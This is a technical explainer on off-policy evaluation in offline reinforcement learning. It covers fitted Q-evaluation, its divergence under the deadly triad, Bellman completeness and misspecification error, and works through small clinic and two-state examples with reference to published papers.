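# Off-policy evaluation in offline reinforcement learning: why direct-method value estimates are unstable and how to check them before deployment

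## What does the direct method estimate, and how is it trained?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for repeated decisions. At each step a system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and the situation then changes, partly because of the action. A policy is the rule that picks the actions. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how much reward a policy would collect, using only records from a different policy.

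Off-policy evaluation is needed when trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommender systems and online education as examples. The environment in these cases includes patients, users or students, and people are hard to simulate accurately. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, add that deploying a policy without a good estimate of its performance can be unethical or even illegal.

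The direct method fits a model to the logged data, either of future reward or of the environment itself, and uses it to estimate the policy's value. Its most common form is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a sequence of ordinary regressions. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) attributes FQE's continued popularity to its simple implementation and its compatibility with almost any supervised-learning technique. But FQE generates its own regression targets during training, which causes many of the problems with its estimates.

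### A two-state clinic

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r$ after each action, and probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) uses a sepsis simulator in which the state records diabetes status and four vital signs. The eight actions are the combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 for survival or −1 for death, and comes only at the end.

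A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The target policy is the one whose value the analyst wants, and the behaviour policy is the one that collected the data. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. The policy value is the expected return when the target policy runs from the initial states:

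$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',\pi)\,\big|\,s,a\,\big],\qquad Q^\pi(s',\pi)=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a').$$

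Anyone who knows the Q-function can get the policy value by averaging $Q^\pi(s_0,\pi)$ over the initial states $s_0$.

We can show the arithmetic with a clinic much simpler than the sepsis simulator. Each day a patient is either unstable or stable, and a clinician either treats or waits. Waiting with a stable patient earns a reward of 1, and treating one earns 0 because of side effects; the patient stays stable in both cases. Either action with an unstable patient earns 0. Treatment makes half of unstable patients stable by the next day, while waiting leaves them all unstable. Three quarters of patients arrive unstable. The discount factor is 0.5, which is far lower than usual but makes the arithmetic easy. The target policy treats unstable patients and waits with stable ones.

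For a stable patient the Bellman equation reads $Q(\text{stable, wait})=1+0.5\,Q(\text{stable, wait})$, so the value is 2. For an unstable one,

$$Q(\text{unstable, treat})=0+0.5\big[\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\,Q(\text{unstable, treat})\big]=\tfrac23 .$$

The policy value is therefore $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot 2=1$. This is an expectation, and individual returns vary around it. For example, an unstable patient has a return of 1 if they recover after one treatment, 0.5 after two, or 0.25 after three.

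### What the records leave out

That calculation used the transition probabilities, which an analyst with a log of past patients does not have. The analyst also has no equivalent of the held-out labelled examples used in supervised learning, which can score any candidate model because the labels are correct whichever model is tested. By the bound that Jiang and Xie quote, 10,000 held-out images put a classifier's measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability.

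A log of decisions has no such labels. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, described this problem for single decisions, such as a website's choice of advertisement. The site records whether a user clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the user would have clicked on another. Repeated decisions leave even more unobserved, because a different action today would also have led to different states tomorrow. Tang and Wiens point out that the returns in a held-out set of patients therefore reflect the policy that treated them and cannot be used as validation scores for a new one. Suppose the clinicians in the example tossed a coin each day between treating and waiting. Their patients' expected return is 0.4, while the target policy's is 1. Collecting more records would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

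In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) sort off-policy evaluation methods into direct methods, importance weighting and combined estimators. Importance weighting reweights the observed returns by how much more likely the recorded actions are under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. Combined estimators, the best known of which are called "doubly robust", use weighted data to correct a fitted value estimate.

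Whatever the family, the answer depends on whether the log contains the right situations. Occupancy is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

In the clinic example, the target policy has occupancy 0.5 on treating an unstable patient, 0.5 on waiting with a stable one, and zero on the other two pairs. Each pair's reward times its occupancy sums to 0.5. Dividing by $1-\gamma=0.5$ gives 1, the same policy value as before.

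Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the target policy visits. If each of the four pairs makes up a quarter of the log, the density ratio (occupancy divided by data frequency) is 2 on both pairs the target policy visits, which is acceptably low. If the clinicians had never treated an unstable patient, the log would contain no data on the pair that makes up half of the occupancy, but a neural network would still output a value for it. Dudík and colleagues had already warned of a milder problem, that a reward model fitted without regard to the target policy can be accurate mainly on states and actions that policy never visits.

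### Fitted Q-evaluation, round by round

For single decisions, the direct method of Dudík and colleagues fits one regression to predict the reward from the context and the action, then averages the predictions for the actions the target policy would take. For repeated decisions, the regression would need to predict the target policy's long-run return, but nobody observed that return, so the data contain no label for it. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) constructs the label by adding one observed reward to its current estimate of the remaining return.

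Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced the method in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They wanted to learn policies that respect limits, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane, and needed to check from existing data alone whether a candidate policy stayed within them. The algorithm is as follows, written with rewards to maximise instead of the paper's costs to minimise.

1. Choose a class of functions $\mathcal F$ and a starting function $Q_0$ in it. Le and colleagues start from a random function, Voloshin and colleagues from zero.
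2. For every recorded transition $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, compute the bootstrapped target $y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',\pi(s_i'))$.
3. Fit the next function by least squares: $Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds.
5. Average over the $m$ recorded initial states: $\hat J(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}Q_K\big(s_0^{(j)},\pi\big)$.

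The reward and the next state in the target come from the record. The next action comes from the target policy, which the analyst can query at any state, rather than from what the clinician did next. If the target policy is stochastic, the target averages over the policy's possible next actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) computes this average exactly when there are finitely many actions, and approximates it with 64 sampled actions per next state in robot tasks with continuous controls.

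Suppose the clinic's log has 100 records of each state-action pair, and 50 of the 100 treated unstable patients became stable. Let $\mathcal F$ be a table with one entry per pair, so the regression averages the targets for each pair. Every entry starts at zero.

In round 1 all next-state values are zero, so the targets are the rewards: 1 for waiting with a stable patient and 0 for everything else. In round 2 the target for waiting with a stable patient becomes $1+0.5\cdot1=1.5$. The 50 treated unstable patients who recovered have the target $0.5\cdot1=0.5$, the other 50 have 0, and the regression averages these to 0.25. In round 3 the same two groups have targets $0.5\cdot1.5=0.75$ and $0.5\cdot0.25=0.125$, which average to 0.4375.

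| Round | Unstable, treat | Unstable, wait | Stable, wait | Stable, treat | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the values start at zero, round $k$ gives the expected discounted reward over the first $k$ days. Tang and Wiens therefore treat the number of rounds as the evaluation horizon and set it to 20 for episodes of at most 20 steps.

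How many rounds are enough depends on the discount factor. An exact Bellman update shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the factor $\gamma$:

$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q_k-Q^\pi\big|\le\gamma^k\max_{s,a}\big|Q_0-Q^\pi\big|.$$

The error is guaranteed to fall below 1% of its initial value after seven rounds at $\gamma=0.5$ and after 459 rounds at $\gamma=0.99$, or sooner if the episodes have fewer steps than that. This guarantee also depends on using a table, which can represent any values the update produces. With a more restricted class of functions, the loop can diverge even with unlimited data.

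The loop can also converge to a wrong estimate. If 45 of the 100 treated patients had recovered by chance, it would have converged just as smoothly, to 0.97.

FQE does not need the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions, so it can be used in some applications where importance weighting cannot. In *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (2026), each action is a whole function, for which a probability density generally does not exist. Importance weighting needs a ratio of densities, so the paper extends FQE instead.

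The loop can also evaluate the behaviour policy if the analyst computes the target with the recorded next action instead of the target policy's choice. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) estimates the value of the clinicians' policy this way, so that both values in the comparison come from the same estimator. In the two-state clinic, this version would converge to 0.4.

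### Neural networks and the target network

A neural network cannot solve a regression in one stroke. Implementations replace each full regression with a limited number of gradient steps on small random batches of records, and they keep two copies of the network. The copy with parameters $\theta$ learns. The other, the target network, has parameters $\bar\theta$ and supplies the next-state values:

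$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

The gradient steps change only $\theta$. At set intervals, the program copies $\theta$ into $\bar\theta$ and begins a new round. Without the frozen copy, every gradient step would shift the targets along with the predictions. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) and *DT²* (2026) both describe FQE this way. The deep Q-network, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, popularized the technique, and *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) equates that network's frozen copy with the previous round's function $Q_{k-1}$ in FQE.

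Some programs instead move the target network slightly toward the current network at every step, using the update $\bar\theta\leftarrow\rho\,\bar\theta+(1-\rho)\,\theta$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives $\rho\approx0.999$ as a typical setting. With that setting, the weight on an old set of parameters halves in about 700 steps.

The rounds can be short. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* tries 50 or 100 rounds of 10 or 25 regression steps each, so a complete fit takes between 500 and 2,500 steps.

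Stopping a regression early leaves the estimates for rare pairs further from their targets than those for common pairs. In the clinic table, suppose each gradient step moves an entry towards its target by a fraction equal to that pair's share of the records. Ten steps then close 94% of the gap for a pair that makes up a quarter of the log, but less than 10% for a pair that makes up 1%. A full regression closes both gaps entirely, however rare the pair.

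Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out the general version of this for models that are linear in a set of features. One gradient step per target is temporal-difference (TD) learning, infinitely many steps amount to a full regression, and a target network sits in between. All of them try to solve the same linear system,

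$$(\Sigma_{\text{cov}}-\gamma\,\Sigma_{\text{cr}})\,\theta=b,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ averages the products of features at the recorded state-action pairs, $\Sigma_{\text{cr}}$ averages the products between those features and the features one step later under the target policy, and $b$ averages the products of features and rewards. The algorithms differ only in the matrix that multiplies the remaining error at each update. For TD learning with step size $\alpha$ it is $\alpha I$, which treats all directions alike. For a full regression it is $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}$ (when that inverse exists), which adjusts for how often the data contain each direction. For $t$ steps per target it is $\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}(I-\alpha\Sigma_{\text{cov}})^i$, which passes from the one to the other as $t$ grows.

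Wu and colleagues show that keeping the target network frozen for longer can make training more or less stable. TD learning can converge where full regression does not, and the reverse also happens. If some features are linear combinations of others, taking more steps per target without lowering the learning rate can itself cause divergence.

### Fitting a model of the environment instead

The direct method also has a model-based form, in which the analyst learns a model of the environment and then runs the target policy inside it. With few states, the analyst can estimate the transition probabilities by counting, for example by taking the fraction of treated unstable patients who recovered, and then solve the Bellman equation for the policy's value. On the clinic's log, this gives exactly the values that the FQE table converges to, because FQE with an unrestricted table and the counted model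 solve the same equations. With many states, Tang and Wiens fit one regression for the change in the patient's features and another for the reward, then simulate a fixed number of steps from the recorded initial states. The same model can be used to evaluate any number of candidate policies, whereas FQE must be rerun for each. In 2019, Voloshin and colleagues thought the model-based form was perhaps the most common direct method. More recently, *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates trajectories with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and tests them on tasks up to 768 steps long.

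### The evaluator, the critic and the real return

Papers on offline reinforcement learning report several quantities as the value of a policy. One is the real return, which is the reward the policy collects when it is run. This figure is usually an average over a finite number of runs. Voloshin and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 simulated runs per policy. FQE estimates the expected real return of a policy that stays fixed throughout the fitting.

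A critic is a Q-function inside an algorithm that is still learning its policy. It trains on almost the same loss as FQE, but the policy keeps changing while the critic learns, and in many algorithms the policy moves towards the actions the critic currently scores highly. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows how different the two regimes can be. Its iterative algorithm gives the critic a single gradient step for each version of the policy, while its one-step algorithm trains the evaluation to convergence before improving the policy. In fitted Q-iteration, the older method from which Le and colleagues derived FQE, the training target uses the best next action according to the current estimate instead of the target policy's action. *Reinforcement Learning* uses "fitted Q evaluation" for a method with that maximum in its target, which most other authors would call fitted Q-iteration.

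In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task on simulated control problems and ran each policy for 100 episodes to get its actual value. They compared that value with the estimates from the policy's own critic and from a fresh FQE fit on the same data. The critics overestimated on every task. The overestimation was worst for D4PG, an algorithm that optimises against its critic with nothing to keep it near the behaviour policy. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, the critics made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. FQE, which uses the same update rule but keeps the policy fixed, overestimated substantially less, which suggests that much of the critics' excess came from training critic and policy together. FQE still had some error, and its estimates were furthest from the actual values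 for the D4PG policies.

Applied work has since added precautions. To choose a policy, the 2025 ventilation study first keeps the 10% of training checkpoints whose actions the patient data cover best, then compares their FQE values.

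## Why can the estimate diverge even with unlimited data?

In the clinic example, enough records would have brought FQE's table as close to the true values as the analyst wanted. That guarantee requires a separate entry for every state-action pair, and most real problems have too many states for a table. When states share parameters, FQE can diverge even with infinitely many records, exact regressions and a function class that contains the true answer. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) shows this with an example that has two states and one parameter.

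### Two states and one parameter

State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. There are no actions to choose and every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The analyst models the value of state 1 as $\theta$ and the value of state 2 as $2\theta$. Setting $\theta=0$ gives both true values, so the function class is realizable.

Suppose half the data come from each state. Both states lead to state 2, whose current estimate is $2\theta_{k-1}$, so both have the target $2\gamma\theta_{k-1}$. The next regression minimises

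$$(\theta-2\gamma\theta_{k-1})^2+(2\theta-2\gamma\theta_{k-1})^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5\theta=6\gamma\theta_{k-1}$, or

$$\theta_k=\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

The estimate grows without limit whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6, unless it starts at zero. At $\gamma=0.9$, each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08, so 100 rounds multiply it by about 2,200.

The estimates grow because the two states share one parameter. With $\theta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, both targets are 1.8, so state 1's estimate is 0.8 below its target and state 2's is 0.2 above. State 2's estimate moves by 2 for each unit of $\theta$, twice as much as state 1's, but state 1's error is four times as large. So $\theta$ rises, and the next round's targets rise with it.

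The mix of data decides which state wins. If a share $p$ of the data comes from state 1, the factor per round becomes

$$\gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor exceeds 1 when $p$ is above 1/3. It is 0.9 with data from state 2 alone and 1.8 with data from state 1 alone.

Starting at zero, as Voloshin and colleagues do, prevents divergence only in the zero-reward version of this example. Suppose instead that state 1 pays −0.8 and state 2 pays 0.2. At $\gamma=0.9$ the true values are then 1 and 2, which the class still represents exactly, with $\theta=1$. Starting at $\theta=0$ now gives an initial error of 1 in $\theta$. With equal data from both states, that error also grows by 8% a round, reaching about 2,200 after 100 rounds.

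Taking a few small gradient steps per target instead of running a full regression does not prevent divergence either. It lowers the factor to between 1 and 1.08, so the estimate still diverges, but more slowly.

The equation that FQE is meant to solve still has the correct solution. In the linear-system notation of Wu and colleagues, equal data give $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}=2.5$ and $\Sigma_{\text{cr}}=3$. With zero reward, the system is $(2.5-0.9\cdot3)\,\theta=0$, whose only solution is $\theta=0$. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) solves this system directly rather than in rounds, and gets the correct answer from the data on which FQE diverges.

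*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo et al., 2022) gives the conditions under which FQE and LSTD succeed when the true Q-function is linear in the features. Each FQE round multiplies the error by the matrix $\gamma\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{cr}}$. FQE succeeds if this matrix's spectral radius, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. Above 1, the variance caused by a finite sample grows exponentially with the number of rounds. LSTD only requires the linear system it solves to be invertible, which is a strictly weaker condition.

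In the two-state example, invertibility fails only at $p=1/3$, where the system becomes $0\cdot\theta=0$ and every $\theta$ solves it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when invertibility fails, no method in a broad class of linear estimators, including FQE and LSTD, can recover the true values, even from infinite data.

### Why the regression can undo the Bellman update

With unlimited data, an FQE round has two steps. The Bellman update $\mathcal T^\pi$ turns the current function into its expected targets:

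$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma f(s',\pi)\,\big|\,s,a\big].$$

The regression then replaces those targets with the closest function in the class $\mathcal F$. "Closest" means the smallest mean squared distance under the data distribution $\mu$, so the regression is a projection, written $\Pi_\mu$. Together they form the projected Bellman operator:

$$Q_k=\Pi_\mu\,\mathcal T^\pi Q_{k-1}.$$

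The estimate can diverge because the Bellman update and the projection limit error under different measures of distance, and a step that reduces one can increase the other. The Bellman update reduces the largest error over all states and actions (the supremum norm) to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. If the function class is linear, or otherwise closed and convex, the projection never increases the root-mean-square distance between two functions under $\mu$. In one round of the two-state example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and equal data, each step reduces the error under one measure and increases it under the other. The true values are zero, so the estimates are also the errors.

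| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest error | Root-mean-square error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the Bellman update | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| After the regression | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The Bellman update cuts the largest error by 10% but raises the root-mean-square error, because it copies state 2's larger error onto state 1. The regression then lowers the root-mean-square error but raises the largest error, and both end the round higher than they started.

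The conflict disappears when the data come from running the target policy. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves this for the policy's long-run distribution over states. If a state is drawn from that distribution, the next state under the policy has the same distribution. Averaging over possible next states cannot increase a mean square, so the Bellman update multiplies root-mean-square distances under this distribution by at most $\gamma$. The projection uses the same distribution and cannot increase these distances, so the combined step is a contraction.

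A similar argument works for the discounted occupancy $d^\pi$. A fraction $1-\gamma$ of the occupancy comes from the initial states, and the rest is $\gamma$ times the occupancy shifted one step forward. The shifted distribution can therefore exceed $d^\pi$ by at most a factor of $1/\gamma$. This means root-mean-square distances can grow by at most $1/\sqrt\gamma$ before discounting multiplies them by $\gamma$. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* shows that this gives a contraction by $\sqrt\gamma$, or about 0.95 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the two-state process starts in state 1, its occupancy is 0.1 on state 1 and 0.9 on state 2. With data in those proportions, the actual factor is 0.92.

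Convergence is not guaranteed when the data come from another policy. The 1997 paper proves that, for a suitable range of discount factors and any fixed distribution of states, there is a process with zero rewards and a single feature on which temporal-difference learning diverges. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* tested FQE on larger problems, using a version of a seven-state example published by Leemon Baird in 1995 and randomly generated decision processes with few possible transitions. On Baird's example, FQE slowed down as the behaviour and target policies overlapped less. On the random processes, it diverged at high discount factors. Weighting the regressions by the target policy's occupancy kept FQE stable in both cases.

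### The deadly triad

Reinforcement learning researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The two-state example has all three, and removing any one of them makes the estimate converge.

Without function approximation, each state has its own entry and the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. Without bootstrapping, the regression targets would be complete observed returns, which are all zero, so a single fit gives $\theta=0$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that learning from complete returns converges whichever distribution the states come from. Off-policy evaluation usually cannot learn this way because the log does not contain the target policy's returns. With on-policy data, the share of state 1 is at most 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$, well below the divergence threshold of 1/3.

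The example also shows that good coverage does not prevent divergence. With equal data, the density ratios are only 0.2 for state 1 and 1.8 for state 2. The clinic's log had higher ratios, 2 on the pairs that mattered, yet FQE converged on it.

For nonlinear function classes, even on-policy data may not be enough. The 1997 paper gives an example with three states, zero rewards and a one-parameter family of functions that lie along a spiral. Each Bellman update shrinks the current function towards zero but also rotates it, and the nearest point on the spiral is then farther from zero than the current function was. Temporal-difference learning on this family diverges even with on-policy data. The projection argument fails because a spiral is not convex. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their function "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. Fixed-width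 neural networks do not form a convex class either, so the contraction proof does not cover them.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

In supervised learning, it is usually enough for the function class to contain the true function. FQE needs more because it solves a series of regressions, each with a different true function. The target in round $k$ is $\mathcal T^\pi Q_{k-1}$, but realizability only guarantees that the class contains the final answer, $Q^\pi$. In the two-state example, the class contains only pairs of the form $(\theta,2\theta)$, but the Bellman update always produces two equal values, $(2\gamma\theta,2\gamma\theta)$. Every regression except the one at $\theta=0$ is therefore misspecified, and its approximation error is proportional to $\theta$, so the error grows with the estimate.

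Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring the class to be closed under the update:

$$\mathcal T^\pi f\in\mathcal F\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

When the function class is complete, the targets' expected values already lie in the class, so the projection does not change them. With unlimited data, FQE then applies the exact Bellman update repeatedly, and its largest error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round, however the data are distributed, provided that they cover every state-action pair. Completeness usually implies realizability, because repeated updates from any function in the class stay in the class and approach $Q^\pi$.

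A full table is complete because it contains every function. The best-known large-scale case is the linear MDP, in which known features $\phi(s,a)$ determine both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities linearly: $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_R$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$. Substituting these into the Bellman update gives

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big[\theta_R+\gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,f(s',\pi)\Big].$$

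The right-hand side is linear in $\phi$ for every $f$, so the linear class is complete. This is a strong assumption about the environment, because the same features must predict every next state, not just the value of one policy. Jiang and Xie give another case, where the analyst merges states with equivalent rewards and transitions and assigns one value to each group.

Enlarging the function class can also destroy Bellman completeness. In the two-state example with zero rewards, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, since updating zero gives zero. Adding all the other functions $(\theta,2\theta)$ keeps the true answer in the class but breaks completeness and allows FQE to diverge. Adding every remaining function on the two states restores completeness. In supervised learning, enlarging the class never makes its best approximation worse, so an analyst who sees underfitting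 can try a bigger model. Jiang and Xie list this problem with larger classes as one reason model selection is so hard in offline reinforcement learning. An analyst whose FQE estimate diverges cannot assume that a wider network will fix it.

Completeness is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Perdomo and colleagues show that in the linear setting it implies their spectral-radius condition, which can also hold without completeness. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) give another exception, in which they sort the states into groups and fit one value per group by averaging the group's targets. If two candidate functions give targets that differ by at most some amount in every state, their group averages differ by at most that amount too. The regression therefore cannot undo the shrinking done by the Bellman update, and the method converges for any grouping and any sampling distribution within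 the groups, though not necessarily to the true values. In the worst case, however, some condition beyond realizability and coverage is needed, because without one even the best algorithm can need an impractical number of samples.

Completeness also helps only when each regression is run to convergence. Wu and colleagues explain why temporal-difference learning, which takes one gradient step per target, can diverge even when the features can represent every possible function of the state and action. A gradient step for one state-action pair also changes the estimates for pairs with similar features. This doesn't happen if the feature vectors of different pairs are orthogonal, and they prove that the method then converges with a small enough learning rate.

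### When the true Q-function is outside the class

An estimate that converges can still be far from the truth. Keep the two states and $\gamma=0.9$, but let state 2 pay a reward of 1, so that the true values are 9 and 10. Now suppose the analyst's features cannot tell the states apart and the class contains only constants. The constant 9.5 would be within 0.5 of both values. FQE instead solves

$$c=(1-p)\cdot 1+0.9\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=10\,(1-p).$$

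With equal data, the estimate converges smoothly to 5. The fit treats every future step as a random draw from the log, where only half the records have a reward. But the real process moves to state 2 after one step and earns the reward from then on.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound the error of such groupings by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference between true values within a group. Here the bound is $10\cdot1=10$. If all the data came from state 1, FQE would converge to 0 and be wrong by exactly 10 in state 2.

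Miyaguchi, in *Asymptotically Exact Error Characterization of Offline Policy Evaluation with Misspecified Linear Models* (2021), derived the error that remains with unlimited data for any linear direct method. The result covers both LSTD and the limit of linear FQE, which are equal when both exist. It requires an invertible system, which Miyaguchi calls compatibility. The estimate's error then tends to

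$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\;\to\;-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[R_B(s,a)\,R_\chi(s,a)\big].$$

$R_B=\mathcal T^\pi Q^\sharp-Q^\sharp$ is the Bellman residual at the fitted solution $Q^\sharp$. $R_\chi$ is the residual from the best linear fit to the density ratio $d^\pi/\mu$ in the same features.

The derivation starts with the error of any value estimate, which equals $-1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of its $R_B$ over the target policy's occupancy. Weighting $R_B$ by the density ratio turns this into an average over the data. The fitted solution leaves $R_B$ uncorrelated with every feature in the data, so subtracting any linear function of the features from the density ratio doesn't change the weighted average. Subtracting the best linear fit reduces the density ratio to $R_\chi$.

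For the constant class with equal data from each state and a start in state 1, $R_B$ is −0.5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. The density ratios are 0.2 and 1.8, and their best constant fit is 1, so $R_\chi$ is −0.8 and 0.8. The product of $R_B$ and $R_\chi$ averages 0.4, and multiplying by −10 gives an error of −4. This equals the estimate of 5 minus the true policy value of 9.

The error is zero if either residual is zero. $R_B$ is zero exactly when the true Q-function is in the class. $R_\chi$ is zero when the density ratio is a linear function of the features, even if the Q-function is not. In the example, if 10% of the data come from state 1, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, and FQE converges to the correct policy value of 9, although its value for state 2 is wrong. The second condition can remove the error even though FQE never estimates a density ratio, but an analyst can seldom count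 on it because it depends on how the unknown occupancy relates to the features.

FQE's error can also be very large when the function class fits the true values closely but not exactly. In the earlier example with estimates $\theta$ and $2\theta$, suppose the reward is 0.01 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The true values are then 0.01 and 0, so $\theta=0$ is off by at most 0.01. But if 33% of the data come from state 1, just under the divergence threshold of 1/3, FQE converges to 0.825 and 1.65. The error grows arbitrarily large as the share approaches 1/3 from below. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that on-policy data prevent this, because the root-mean-square error of the limit is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best function in the class.

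Miyaguchi notes that the mean square of $R_\chi$ can only fall as the feature set grows, but there is no such guarantee for $R_B$. One safe way to add features is to divide the state-action space into a grid and fit one value per cell. Such features are always compatible, and the estimate converges to the true policy value if the cells shrink slowly enough as data accumulate and the data density is bounded away from zero over the whole space. However, convergence can be slow. If the density ratio varies smoothly, the error bound falls like $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ for $n$ records in $d$ dimensions, so with four dimensions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many records.

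## Why does the estimate keep moving while a neural network trains?

Analysts who run FQE with a neural network usually plot the average of $Q_\theta(s_0,\pi)$ over the recorded initial states against the number of gradient steps. With exact regressions on unlimited data, as in the previous section's examples, this plot would be a noise-free sequence of points. But a network is trained in small steps on random batches of records, and its curve can jitter around a level, drift slowly, explode, or flatten out at a wrong value. These patterns have different causes, and one curve can show several of them.

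### Jitter around a level

Much of the jitter comes from the random batches. In the clinic example, suppose the program updates only the entry for treating an unstable patient, and every other value is already correct. Each step draws one record and moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to that record's target. The target is 1 if the patient recovered and 1/3 if not. The correct value is 2/3, which no single record has as its target, so the entry never comes to rest. Its long-run standard deviation is

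$$\frac13\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}},$$

or 0.076 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.038 at $\alpha=0.025$. A quarter of the step size therefore gives half the jitter. Averaging 100 records per step would divide it by ten.

*A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (Van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) proves a more general result for temporal-difference learning with a frozen target. Under the paper's stability condition, the parameters approach a ball around the solution rather than the solution itself. For linear models, the bound on the ball's radius is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$. The bound does not depend on the number of steps between target refreshes, though the actual error may.

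Their condition requires a change in the frozen target to move each update by less than the update contracts. In the two-state example with estimates $\theta$ and $2\theta$, equal data and $\gamma=0.9$, the target's effect is $2.7\alpha$ and the contraction is $2.5\alpha$ for small $\alpha$. The example fails the condition, as expected, because its estimate diverges.

Target refreshes also move the estimate. If every regression ran to completion, the estimate would stay level between refreshes and jump after each one, as it did from round to round in the clinic's table. Gradual target updates smooth out these jumps.

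A refresh also copies the network's current error into the next round's targets. If a state always leads back to itself and has its own table entry, a fraction $\gamma$ of its error carries over each round. If each regression also adds a fresh random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the long-run standard deviation of the total error is $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. This is $1.15\sigma$ at $\gamma=0.5$ but $7.1\sigma$ at $\gamma=0.99$, where half of any error is still present 69 rounds later. At high discount factors, random errors can therefore make the curve wander slowly even when it has no trend.

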